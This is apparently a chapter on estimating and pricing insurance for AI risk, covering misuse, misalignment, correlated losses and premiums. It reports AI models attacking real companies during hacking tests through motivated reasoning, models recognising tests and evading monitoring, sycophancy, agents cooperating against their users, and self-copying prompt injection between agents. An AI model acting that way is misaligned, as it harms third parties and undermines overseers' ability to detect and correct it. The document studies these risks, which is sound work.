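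The two exceptions, ransomware against large firms and espionage, reflect the method more than they reflect crime. Estimated losses fell partly because Claude expected AI tools to get in the way of experienced attackers. But Claude also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI, which lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same. In the $4 million example, narrowing each range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5 would cut the expected loss from $9.8 million to $4.5 million.

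On the one scenario that both the experts and Claude estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The risk model multiplies these estimates together, so the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the experts' estimates as with Claude's. If the other eight models have the same gap, they understate the effect of AI.

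The human answers had problems too. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however hard. Experts did not reliably give wider ranges when their guesses were further from the group's. Murray and colleagues measured this with a correlation, which would be 1 if an expert's range widened exactly in step with the distance from the group. It averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

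They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and insurers should take that advice seriously. Neither benchmark measures persuasion, yet the scenario with the largest increase depends on it. The risk models also assume that safeguards do not limit attackers' use of the AI, which is more realistic for AI models that anyone can download than for those a provider monitors. Data on failed attacks are as scarce here as elsewhere.

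The results have also become dated quickly. In April 2026, according to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic unveiled a version of Mythos that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. An insurer adapting these models today should probably start closer to the setting in which AI solves every task. Even then, the models' structure is more useful than their dollar figures, because an insurer can use it to identify exactly which guess it disagrees with.

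### Attackers who adapt

Insurers have long estimated the risk of rare storms by simulating thousands of possible seasons. This works because a hurricane's path doesn't depend on which houses have storm shutters. Criminal misuse is harder to simulate this way because criminals look for weak targets and change their methods when the old ones stop working.

Suppose criminals attack each of 1,000 firms once a year and succeed 10% of the time, for a total of 100 successful attacks. Half of the firms then install a safeguard that stops 90% of the attacks that would have succeeded. If the criminals don't change their targets, the total falls to 55, with 50 at the unprotected firms and 5 at the protected ones. But if they move all their attempts to the unprotected firms, there are still 100 successful attacks. The safeguard protects the firms that have it, but an insurer that covers all 1,000 sees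 no drop in successful attacks.

Unlike hail damage, a successful attack can also spread from one firm to others. A criminal who finds a trick that works on one firm's agent will try it on every other firm with the same agent, and may sell it. A long quiet period can therefore end abruptly, and last year's success rate reflects only the tricks that criminals knew then.

Murray and colleagues treat this as a reason to keep replacing their models. They give the example of the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to lock its victims' files and steal copies, but now increasingly just steals copies. A model that includes a file-locking step would miss many of the newer attacks. Their estimates also assume that defences do not improve, although defenders also have access to AI.

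Zhu cites earlier game-theoretic work that models the attacker, the customer and the insurer together, so that each responds to what the others do. Unlike a fixed success rate, such a model can predict that attackers will move to unprotected firms. However, it needs assumptions about what attackers want and know, and insurers have little data on either. As a practical compromise, an insurer can run the simulation twice, once with attackers who ignore a new safeguard and once with attackers who switch targets, and treat the difference in the results as part of the uncertainty.

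### The chain for misalignment

Misalignment needs a different chain, because there may be no attacker. A model must have a harmful tendency, it must get an opportunity to act on it, and the safeguards must fail. The annual probability of a harmful event is

$$P=P(\text{tendency})\times P(\text{opportunity}\mid\text{tendency})\times P(\text{safeguards fail}\mid\text{both})$$

where the vertical bar means "given". Multiplying by the average damage gives the expected loss.

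Suppose there is a 10% chance that a widely used model has a harmful tendency that its developer has missed, and a 20% chance that such a model gets an opportunity in a given year to harm many customers at once. If safeguards fail 5% of the time, the annual probability of such harm is 0.1%.

The 5% is the number most likely to be wrong. It might come from tests in which the safeguards caught 95% of ordinary mistakes, but in the formula it stands for how often they fail against a model that has a harmful tendency and has already hidden it from its developer. A model that can tell when it is being tested may also be able to tell when it is not being monitored. If the safeguards fail half the time against such a model, the annual probability is 1%, ten times the original estimate, even though the model is no more likely to be misaligned.

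Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows the same dependence, in that safeguards are less likely to work when the misalignment is more severe. Anthropic rates catastrophic harm as "likely to be mitigated" when the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated when it is unknown and pervasive.

The lines of evidence about the tendency itself can also fail together. Anthropic considers unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" based on four lines of evidence. It judges that experience with earlier models and tests of the current models each make such misalignment unlikely, and that deliberate attempts to train misaligned models and the training of the current models each make it somewhat unlikely.

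How much four moderate arguments add up to depends on whether they share a weakness. Suppose that "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, each starting from even odds. If the arguments are independent, their odds multiply:

$$\frac{0.15}{0.85}\times\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times\frac{0.15}{0.85}\approx0.0057$$

That is a probability of about 0.6%. If all four arguments rely on observing models that behave well when observed, they amount to little more than one argument, and the probability stays near 15%. In its report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

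### A real case of steps failing together

The break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests are an example of this. Anthropic first blamed them mainly on a configuration mistake. By the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

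An analyst working before the event would have been wrong to treat three unlikely conditions as independent and multiply their probabilities. The conditions were that a model attacks a real company, that its usual safeguards are off, and that a supposedly closed test is connected to the internet. The model was attacking because it was in a hacking test, and Anthropic had switched off its safeguards for the same reason, so only the internet connection was an accident.

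How much an insurer can trust a clean record also depends on how thorough the search for incidents was. The scan that found the first three break-ins missed a batch of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this batch contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

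This is reassuring, but four incidents in 481 million transcripts can't be treated as a failure rate. All four happened in tests built by one partner, so they are closer to one observation than to four, and most of the other transcripts offered no similar opportunity for misconduct. The reviewer was also a version of Claude, the system under review, so if Claude had a blind spot for some kind of misconduct, it might both commit it and overlook it.

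Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. An insurer that assumed the filter was working throughout that period would have been wrong.

### METR's review

In its August report, Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In October, METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, published an outside opinion by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded.

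They reached that conclusion mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and put much less weight on the models' training or on Anthropic's safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

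The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. The veto probably did little to soften the reviewers' conclusions, since they published ones unwelcome to Anthropic. A bigger limitation is that the reviewers depended on evidence that Anthropic had selected.

In the chain, a lack of capability keeps the probability low by limiting what a misaligned model could do with an opportunity. At the current pace of progress, models could gain that capability before a one-year policy ends. Effective alignment or safeguards would give an insurer longer-lasting reassurance, but those were the parts that the reviewers found poorly supported.

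METR had been relying on models' limited capability for at least a year. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly on that ground. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and worried that the model's ability to recognize tests had weakened the assessment of its alignment. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for some weeks without a major incident. Like a clean claims record, the absence of a major incident in that period is weak evidence about rare, large acts of sabotage.

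Another risk is that AI could speed up AI research dangerously. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that this risk was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

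An insurer can't easily check any of this for itself. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation.

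The researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that the field is ready for audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Outsiders can't easily tell whether good scores on alignment benchmarks reflect safer models or just training for the test. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months.

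None of these reviews gives the example insurer a number to use. "Low" might mean 1% a year to one reader and 0.01% to another. The reviews also concern catastrophes far larger than the ones the insurer covers. A model too limited to threaten a country could still delete the databases of several hundred software firms, so the insurer should use a higher probability for the catastrophes it covers than METR would give for the larger ones.

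### Combining expert estimates

The example insurer asks three experts for the annual chance that misalignment, an attack or a faulty update causes a failure shared across one provider's customers. All three think there is a 4% chance each year that a serious fault arises and gets an opportunity to spread, and they attribute half of that chance to misalignment. They disagree about how often the safeguards would then fail. Their estimates are 5%, 20% and 50%, which make the annual chance of a shared failure 0.2%, 0.8% and 2%.

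The insurer should ask the three experts for their reasons before averaging their answers. Because the experts split the event into steps, the insurer can see that they disagree only about the safeguards, some of which it may be able to test. If the experts still disagree after a discussion, the insurer needs a rule for combining their answers.

The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by three:

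$$\frac{0.2\%+0.8\%+2\%}{3}=1.0\%$$

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root:

$$\sqrt[3]{0.2\%\times0.8\%\times2\%}\approx0.68\%$$

An insurer that wants the expected loss needs the arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates. Suppose each expert is equally likely to be right, and the insurer provides 3,000 years of cover, with 1,000 years at each expert's estimated failure rate. It would pay for 2 shared failures in the first thousand years, 8 in the second and 20 in the third, for a total of 30, or 1.0% a year. If each failure cost $100 million, the average cost would be $1 million a year, but an insurer that used the geometric mean would set aside only $680,000.

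Murray and colleagues combine their experts' answers in the same way. Each run of their simulation picks one expert at random and uses that expert's answers for every term, so the average over all runs gives each expert equal weight. This also preserves any tendency of an expert to be pessimistic across all terms, which would be lost if each term were averaged separately.

The geometric mean keeps one alarmist from dominating the estimate. If the third expert said 50% instead of 2%, the arithmetic mean would jump to about 17%, while the geometric mean would rise only to 2%. But the geometric mean gives a confident optimist far more influence. If the first expert said one in a million instead of 0.2%, the geometric mean would fall from 0.68% to 0.05%, while the arithmetic mean would fall only to 0.93%. The geometric mean is therefore more dangerous for an insurer, because one optimist can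 remove most of the expected loss. An insurer that distrusts an extreme answer can give that expert less weight and still use the arithmetic mean.

Giving the experts equal weight is a judgement, and experience will correct it only slowly. Ten years without a shared failure would raise the first expert's weight slightly, but would lower the average only from 1.0% to 0.94%. Three experts who have read the same papers may also share the same mistake, which no method of averaging would reveal.

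The example insurer uses 1.0% a year.

### The nuclear precedent

Insurers have had to rely on judgement about an unfamiliar technology before. In the early decades of commercial nuclear power, American insurers reportedly expected about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). A 1975 government study estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. It split accidents into steps and multiplied the probabilities of the steps, much as SaferAI does for cyberattacks.

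In 1979 part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, after roughly 500 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States. The chance of at least one such accident by then was about 71% at the insurers' rate and about 2.5% at the government's, so the accident favoured the insurers' estimate by nearly 30 to 1.

The accident also exposed a weakness in the government's method. A relief valve stuck open, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling that would have protected the core. The stuck valve had produced the misleading readings, so the equipment failure and the human error were not independent. A year earlier, an official review of the study had concluded that it greatly understated its own uncertainty.

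The insurers' estimate fits the later record much less well. American reactors have run for about another 4,500 reactor-years without a core melt, whereas the insurers' rate implies about 11 more serious accidents. Over the whole period, the rate is about one core melt per 5,000 reactor-years, so the insurers' estimate was about 12 times too high and the government's about 4 times too low. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the insurers, because they may have counted incidents less severe than a core melt, and the industry changed its training and equipment after 1979.

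The insurers' judgement was therefore a useful warning in 1979, but a poor long-run forecast. Underestimating a risk is also more dangerous for an insurer than overestimating it, which may have made the nuclear insurers pessimistic. If the three AI experts overestimate the risk by as much as the nuclear insurers did, the true chance of a shared failure is about 0.08% a year. If they underestimate it by as much as the government study did, the true chance is about 4% a year.

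## Modelling large losses and losses that hit many policyholders at once

So far, the example insurer has estimated a 1.25% annual chance of an ordinary claim at each firm and, by averaging three experts' estimates, a 1% annual chance of a failure shared across one provider's customers. Its only estimate of severity is an average of $0.8 million per ordinary claim. Averages can be very misleading when a few losses are much larger than the rest.

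### Why the average claim misleads

Nobody has enough AI claims to show how their sizes vary, but cyber claims give some idea. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers about 70,000 American claims, which insurers pooled through CyberAcuView, for incidents from January 2019 to October 2025. Half of the paid claims involved losses above $83,000, 10% above $920,000, and 2.5% above $5 million. Verizon deliberately left out the exact mean but says it has seven figures, so the mean is larger than 90% of these losses.

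An insurer with only a few claims will often underestimate such an average. With 20 claims, there is a 60% chance that none comes from the top 2.5% of the distribution, in which case the insurer's estimate will probably be too low until a very large claim arrives.

Loss sizes also change over time. Between 2019 and 2024, the median loss rose by about 80% and the level that only 2.5% of losses exceeded rose from $2.44 million to $5.14 million, while American consumer prices rose by about 23%.

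### Fitting a curve to the largest losses

Actuaries often model large losses separately, because a curve that fits thousands of small claims can fit the few large ones badly. They choose a threshold *u*, keep only the losses above it, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which those losses exceed it:

$$P(X>u+y\mid X>u)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale β stretches or shrinks all the amounts. The shape ξ controls how slowly the probability falls as losses get larger, and a distribution with a positive ξ is called heavy-tailed. A theorem from the 1970s justifies using this curve by showing that, for most common distributions, the amounts above a high enough threshold approximately follow it, whatever the smaller losses look like. Choosing the threshold takes judgement, because ordinary losses distort the fit if it is too low and hardly any data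 are left if it is too high.

When ξ is below 1, losses above the threshold exceed it by β/(1 − ξ) on average. If β is $1 million, that average is $2 million when ξ is 0.5 and $10 million when ξ is 0.9. When ξ is 1 or more, the average is infinite. Each loss is still finite, but the average of the observed losses never settles, because a new loss is eventually large enough to pull it up again.

An insurer may not be able to tell whether the average loss is finite. With 20 losses above the threshold and a fitted ξ of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.4, so the data are compatible with both an average of $2 million and an infinite one.

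Verizon's three percentiles are enough for a rough fit. If the threshold is the median of $83,000, 20% of the losses above it exceed $920,000 and 5% exceed $5 million. The curve that passes through both points has a β of about $174,000 and a ξ of about 1.18. Because ξ is above 1, the average loss under this curve is infinite. The table shows what an insurer would pay on average for a loss above $83,000 under this curve, at different policy limits and with no deductible.

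| Policy limit | Average payment |
|---:|---:|
| $1 million | $0.4 million |
| $10 million | $1.0 million |
| $100 million | $1.7 million |
| $1 billion | $2.8 million |

Each tenfold increase in the limit adds more to the average loss than the one before. A real firm can't lose an unlimited amount, but the average then depends mostly on the maximum loss the insurer assumes, which is hard to estimate from the data.

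A fit to three rounded numbers is far too crude for setting prices. The data also mix small and large firms, which can make the tail look heavier than it is for either group, but this explains only part of the result. The top 2.5% of losses starts at about 60 times the median for all firms, about 26 times for firms with revenue below $25 million, and about 78 times for firms with revenue above $250 million. An insurer of large firms would therefore find it even harder to estimate an average loss than the pooled data suggest.

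### What a policy limit leaves out

A limit keeps the insurer's average payment finite whatever the value of ξ. The example insurer's $0.8 million is an average of payments after deductibles and limits. But a limit does not reduce the loss itself, and the policyholder or its victims bear whatever the insurer does not pay.

Claims data understate the largest losses. Software supply chain incidents, in which malware or a serious bug gets into a widely used program, make up only 2% of the claims in Verizon's data, but the top 2.5% of them exceed $100 million. According to Verizon, even those figures reflect the caps on cover rather than what the victims lost.

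Cyberwrite, which sells risk models to insurers, compared 26 well-documented attacks with the largest claims in the same data. Hinton (2026) reports in *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* that losses from the attacks were up to 140 times the benchmark for top claims. Cyberwrite chose incidents serious enough to be well documented, so the comparison doesn't show how large the gap usually is. Cyberwrite also recommends that insurers set limits using the kind of estimate it sells.

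### Large events as reference points

Insurers can also compare their estimates with individual disasters. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It is probably the closest precedent for a bad update to a widely used AI model, because one supplier's mistake reached thousands of firms within hours. Parametrix, a company that insures cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion, of which cyber policies would cover only 10–20%.

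The CrowdStrike outage is a poor guide to failures that are harder to see. The crashes were obvious, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour. Losses from a faulty model could build up for weeks before anyone connects them. Firms also mainly lost working time in the outage, whereas faulty agents might send money to the wrong people or harm strangers who then sue.

The size of a loss can be uncertain even after it happens. Rosanes reports industry estimates of between $5 billion and $15 billion for the cost of an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025. Forecasts of future losses should differ by much more than this factor of three.

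The largest recent theft was from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from it, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported. The case shows how much a single firm can lose when attackers reach assets that are easy to move and hard to recover. It doesn't help insurers estimate accumulation, because there was one main victim, and few software firms hold billions of dollars that an intruder could transfer. The attackers hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools, but it is unclear how much of the loss to attribute to AI. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps in the attack needed no AI.

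The PHP2Shell flaws, which became public the same month, may turn out to be a catastrophe or a near miss. They affect PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, and let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. PHP's maintainers released fixes on October 21, but Amazon had seen attempts to exploit the flaws four days earlier. Attempts soon numbered in the millions. By November 4, cyber insurers had not received large numbers of claims, according to *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton, 2026). Tiago Henriques of the cyber insurer Coalition considers the delay normal and expects claims to follow.

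PHP2Shell shows how many firms can share one weakness, but not yet how many of them will suffer a loss. Suppose 700 of an insurer's 1,000 customers run PHP, and a flaw costs each firm it harms $1 million. The total loss is $7 million if the flaw harms 1% of the 700, and $350 million if it harms half of them.

### Where shared losses come from

Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss at one customer but can't easily price a failure at an AI supplier that hits many customers at once. A paper by Trout, Kalinich and others lists six sources of such widespread losses.

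Model providers get the most attention. A provider can cause trouble by deliberately changing a model. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because the model had become sycophantic and was reinforcing some users' delusions. A model can also become unavailable. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a paper by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum from the risk modelling company CyberCube, describes how the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Fable 5 three days after its release in June 2026. Anthropic released it again on July 1.

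Trout and colleagues see two reasons why a provider's failure might not reach all of its customers. Each provider offers several families of models that tend to fail in different ways, and most developers of AI applications keep a backup with another provider. The backup helps in an outage because the application can detect that the model has stopped responding and switch. It helps much less if the model keeps responding but makes bad decisions, because the application gets no signal that it should switch.

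*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* argues that model failures are harder to insure than hurricanes because a hurricane is an outside event with a measurable strength, while a flaw in a model has no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity. The argument works for flawed behaviour but less well for outages, whose severity can be measured by how many hours they last.

Cyber insurers have for years modelled outages at Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. Even if a policyholder divides its agents between two model providers, both providers may depend on the same cloud host. *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw*, an article in the Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine, links Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds to recent near misses and suggests that actuaries revisit the event frequencies in their catastrophe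 models.

Shared tools can spread losses in the same way. Researchers found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, that affected every agent on the platform and could have exposed sensitive customer data. Agents that move money also tend to rely on a few payment platforms. So far, researchers, not criminals, have found most of the known flaws of this kind.

Nearly all agents share some vulnerabilities, whichever provider a firm uses. Examples are a prompt that defeats the safeguards of many models, and a prompt injection that copies itself from one agent to the next. Trout and colleagues know only of demonstrations of such attacks, none of which caused a major loss. They add that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, which gives hidden flaws less time to do damage. This applies only to the newest parts of a firm's systems, because older software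 such as PHP can remain in use for decades.

A court ruling can raise losses without any technical failure. If an appeal court decides that firms are liable for whatever their agents promise, the expected cost of claims rises for thousands of policyholders on the same day. The ruling may apply to agents' past actions as well as future ones. According to Trout and colleagues, unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

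Interactions among agents are the least understood source. Agents may fail to coordinate, work against each other, or cooperate against the people they are supposed to serve, and changes in one agent's behaviour can spread to others. In early 2023, people prompted Microsoft's Bing chatbot to act as an evil character and posted the results online. Bing then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out. Testing each customer's agent separately would not reveal a loop like this. Trout and colleagues think no more than 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time.

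For now, insurers handle all six sources mainly with exclusions and with limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Accumulation risk from AI is manageable partly because insurers have declined to take it on. Trout and colleagues consider this risk low or manageable today but expect that to change quickly.

### How a catastrophe model works

Insurers estimate shared losses from natural disasters with catastrophe models. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026), for example, puts the world's average insured property loss from such disasters at $171 billion a year. The example insurer can follow the same five steps for a failure at one model provider:

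1. The event set lists what could happen and how likely each event is. A hurricane model may contain tens of thousands of simulated storms, but the example insurer's list has one entry, a shared failure with a 1% annual chance.
2. The exposure map shows which policyholders each event would reach. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 firms run their agents on the affected provider's models.
3. The damage estimate gives the loss at each firm. Suppose 300 of the 400 have given their agents enough authority for the failure to do harm, and each loses $1.5 million, for a total of $450 million.
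4. The contract terms determine how much of that the insurer pays. With a $100,000 deductible and a cap of $1 million per firm on shared failures, it pays $300 million.
5. The loss curve shows the chance that a year's total claims exceed any given amount. To calculate it, the insurer simulates many thousands of years, adds up each year's ordinary and shared losses, and ranks the totals.

At the fourth step, the insurer's loss becomes smaller than society's. If each of the 300 firms lost $15 million instead of $1.5 million, the insurer would still pay $300 million, but the uninsured part would rise from $150 million to $4.2 billion. The cap limits the payment to each firm but not the number of firms that can claim. If the failure harmed all 1,000 firms, the insurer would owe $1 billion.

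### What modellers have built for AI

No modeller appears to have published an AI catastrophe model that completes all five steps. CyberCube (2026) announced a framework on September 1 that is mostly a start on the first step. It sorts possible events into six families: legal exposure from an AI system's design, bad output, bad automated decisions, physical harm, the use of AI to exploit people and machines, and failures in the AI supply chain. The last family includes most of the provider failures that could affect every user of a model at once.

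The framework gives no probabilities or losses, but it includes a grid where insurers can mark which of their policies, from cyber and professional liability to property and car insurance, would pay for each family of event. This helps prepare for the fourth step, because one faulty model could lead to claims under several kinds of policy, and an insurer that adds up only its AI policies would miss the rest. But most of the families describe what goes wrong at one firm. A deepfake that tricks one company's accountant and a self-spreading program that attacks thousands of companies belong to the same family, although only the second is an accumulation event.

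The exposure map may be the hardest part to build. Laux and colleagues point out that an insurer that scans a firm's systems from outside may be able to tell that the firm uses Claude, but can't easily tell what for. Questionnaires help only a little, because the answers quickly go out of date. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks what share of agents rely on the same model providers, cloud hosts and tools. Sometimes even the policyholder doesn't know what its systems rely on. *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers* (Howard, 2026) reports CyberCube's warning that PHP is often built into products whose owners can't fix it and may not realize it is there.

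*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) recommends copulas for the damage estimate. These are functions that link the losses of different firms without changing the distribution for any one of them. The choice of copula can matter more than the correlation an insurer puts into it. Under a Gaussian copula, which is based on the normal distribution, two firms' losses become almost unrelated at the extremes unless the correlation is perfect, while under a t copula extreme losses still tend to occur together. An insurer that picks the Gaussian copula for convenience could therefore greatly underestimate the chance that many policyholders suffer large losses at once.

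According to the paper, there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how strongly extreme losses are linked, so the estimate has to rely on analogues such as cloud outages, software supply chain incidents and faulty model releases. Like the CrowdStrike outage, most of these provide little evidence about a model that keeps working and makes harmful decisions.

Existing cyber models may not be a reliable base for estimating losses from AI agents. AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, described PHP2Shell as the kind of systemic risk that has long worried cyber insurers. *Insurance industry fears potential impacts from PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) reports fears that claims could far exceed what current models predict.

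### Why more customers do not help

Xu and colleagues use a simple model to show why pooling fails when one event can affect many firms. The event occurs during the year with probability *q*. A firm's loss has mean μ₀ and variance σ₀² in a year without the event, and mean μ₁ and variance σ₁² in a year with it. Given whether the event occurs, the firms' losses are independent of one another.

For an insurer with *N* firms, the variance of the average loss has two parts. One comes from individual firms' luck within a given kind of year, and the other comes from which kind of year it turns out to be:

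$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{(1-q)\sigma_0^2+q\,\sigma_1^2}{N}+q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2$$

As the insurer adds firms, the first part shrinks towards zero, but the second stays the same because it doesn't contain *N*. As Xu and colleagues conclude, the variance tends to a positive constant, and the insurer has to deal with the remaining risk through limits, exclusions, reinsurance or public support.

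For the example insurer, ordinary claims cost $10,000 per firm a year. The shared failure adds $300 million across 1,000 firms, or $300,000 per firm, so μ₁ is $310,000. With *q* at 1%, the part that never shrinks has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.01\times0.99}\times\$300{,}000\approx\$29{,}850\text{ per firm}$$

Without the shared failure, growing the portfolio from 1,000 to 100,000 firms would cut the standard deviation of each firm's share from $4,000 to $400. If 30% of the larger portfolio is still exposed to the shared failure, the same growth would cut it only from about $30,200 to $29,900, even though the correlation between any two firms' losses is less than 0.05.

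Spreading customers across providers reduces the variability of losses more than adding customers does. Suppose the 300 exposed firms are divided equally among three providers, each with an independent 1% chance of a shared failure. The expected loss stays the same, but the constant part of the standard deviation falls from about $29,850 to $17,200. An insurer can spread its customers only so far, because three providers have most of the market, and a vulnerability common to all their models would still make them fail at the same time.

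### The 1-in-200-year loss and the tail average

The table shows how the example insurer's loss curve depends on the annual chance of a shared failure. Ordinary claims average $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of about $4 million, and a shared failure adds $300 million. The figures are in millions of dollars and assume that the annual total of ordinary claims is normally distributed. The last column is the tail average for the worst 0.5% of years.

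| Chance of shared failure | Expected claims | 1-in-200-year loss | Tail average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 13.0 | 310 | 313 |
| 0.6% | 11.8 | 306 | 311 |
| 0.4% | 11.2 | 22 | 253 |
| 0.2% | 10.6 | 21 | 137 |
| None | 10.0 | 20 | 22 |

Between 0.6% and 0.4%, the 1-in-200-year loss drops from $306 million to $22 million, although the failure is only slightly less likely and would cost exactly as much. The reason is that the measure marks the point that 0.5% of years exceed. If shared failures happen in 1% of years, they fill the worst 0.5% by themselves, and the mark falls in the middle of the failure years, at about $310 million. If they happen in 0.2% of years, the other 0.3% must come from bad years for ordinary claims. The mark then falls at the mildest of those, about $21 million. (A more realistic, skewed distribution of ordinary claims would put it at about $24 million.)

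The tail average includes the failure years in both cases. At 0.2%, the worst 0.5% of years consists of failure years that cost $310 million on average and bad ordinary years that cost about $22 million:

$$\frac{0.2\times310+0.3\times22}{0.5}\approx137$$

The jump matters because the insurer in the example can't tell whether the true probability of a shared failure is above or below the point where the jump occurs. Using the most optimistic estimate, 0.2%, instead of the experts' average of 1% cuts the 1-in-200-year loss by 93% and the tail average by 56%. At 0.2%, the 1-in-200-year loss is $21 million, less than $1 million more than if shared failures were impossible. If the failure cost $600 million instead of $300 million, that loss would stay at $21 million, but the tail average would rise to about $257 million.

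An insurer that measures its risk only by the 1-in-200-year loss could sell a lot of cover for events with an annual probability just under 0.5% while its measured risk barely changed. The European Union's rules use the 1-in-200-year loss, while Switzerland's use the average loss in the worst 1% of years.

The 1-in-200-year loss can also make diversification look harmful. Suppose two insurers like this one depend on different providers, and each faces a 0.3% chance of a $300 million shared failure. Each has a 1-in-200-year loss of about $22 million. If they merge, the combined company faces about a 0.6% chance that at least one provider fails, and its 1-in-200-year loss rises to about $314 million, seven times the sum of the two separate figures. The tail average falls, as it should, from about $390 million for the two companies added together to about $322 million after the merger.

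The tail average is the better measure for this portfolio, but it is harder to calculate because the insurer has to estimate how large the rarest losses are as well as how often they occur. If losses are heavy-tailed and policies have no limits, the tail average could be infinite. An insurer that wants to use it needs a limit in every policy and a reasonable idea of how many policies one failure could affect.

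## Turning the estimates into a premium

A premium has to cover the claims an insurer expects to pay, the cost of the capital it holds against bad years, and its expenses. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026), a review of insurance for electricity networks, adds that the total must be acceptable to the buyer. The example insurer can probably offer an acceptable premium for ordinary claims, but it will struggle to do so for a failure that hits hundreds of customers at once.

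### Three prices for the same policy

Suppose investors require 8% a year on the insurer's capital, beyond the interest it earns while the insurer holds it. Expenses, such as brokers' commissions, staff and testing, take 25% of the premium. That leaves 75 cents of each premium dollar for claims and capital, so

$$\text{premium}=\frac{\text{expected claims}+0.08\times\text{capital held}}{1-0.25}$$

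The insurer holds enough capital to cover the difference between its 1-in-200-year loss and its expected claims. If its policies exclude the shared failure, the 1-in-200-year loss is $20.3 million and expected claims are $10 million, so it holds $10.3 million, or $10,300 per firm. The table shows the full calculation in dollars per firm for policies that exclude the shared failure and for policies that cover it, at two annual probabilities of that failure.

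| | Excluded | Included at 1% | Included at 0.2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary claims | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Shared-failure claims | 0 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Capital held | 10,300 | 297,000 | 10,400 |
| Cost of capital at 8% | 820 | 23,760 | 830 |
| Expenses | 3,610 | 12,250 | 3,810 |
| **Premium** | **14,430** | **49,010** | **15,240** |

Including the shared failure at a 1% annual probability adds only $3,000 to expected claims but more than triples the premium. Nearly 90% of the increase pays for capital and the expenses charged on top of it, because the insurer has to keep almost $300 million available every year for an event it expects once a century. Each extra percentage point on the cost of capital would add about $4,000 to the premium.

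If the failure has a 0.2% chance of happening, including it adds only about $800. It would still cost $300 million, but the 1-in-200-year measure excludes it because it is rarer than that. If it happened, the insurer would have only about $26 million in premiums and capital to pay for it, and would go bankrupt.

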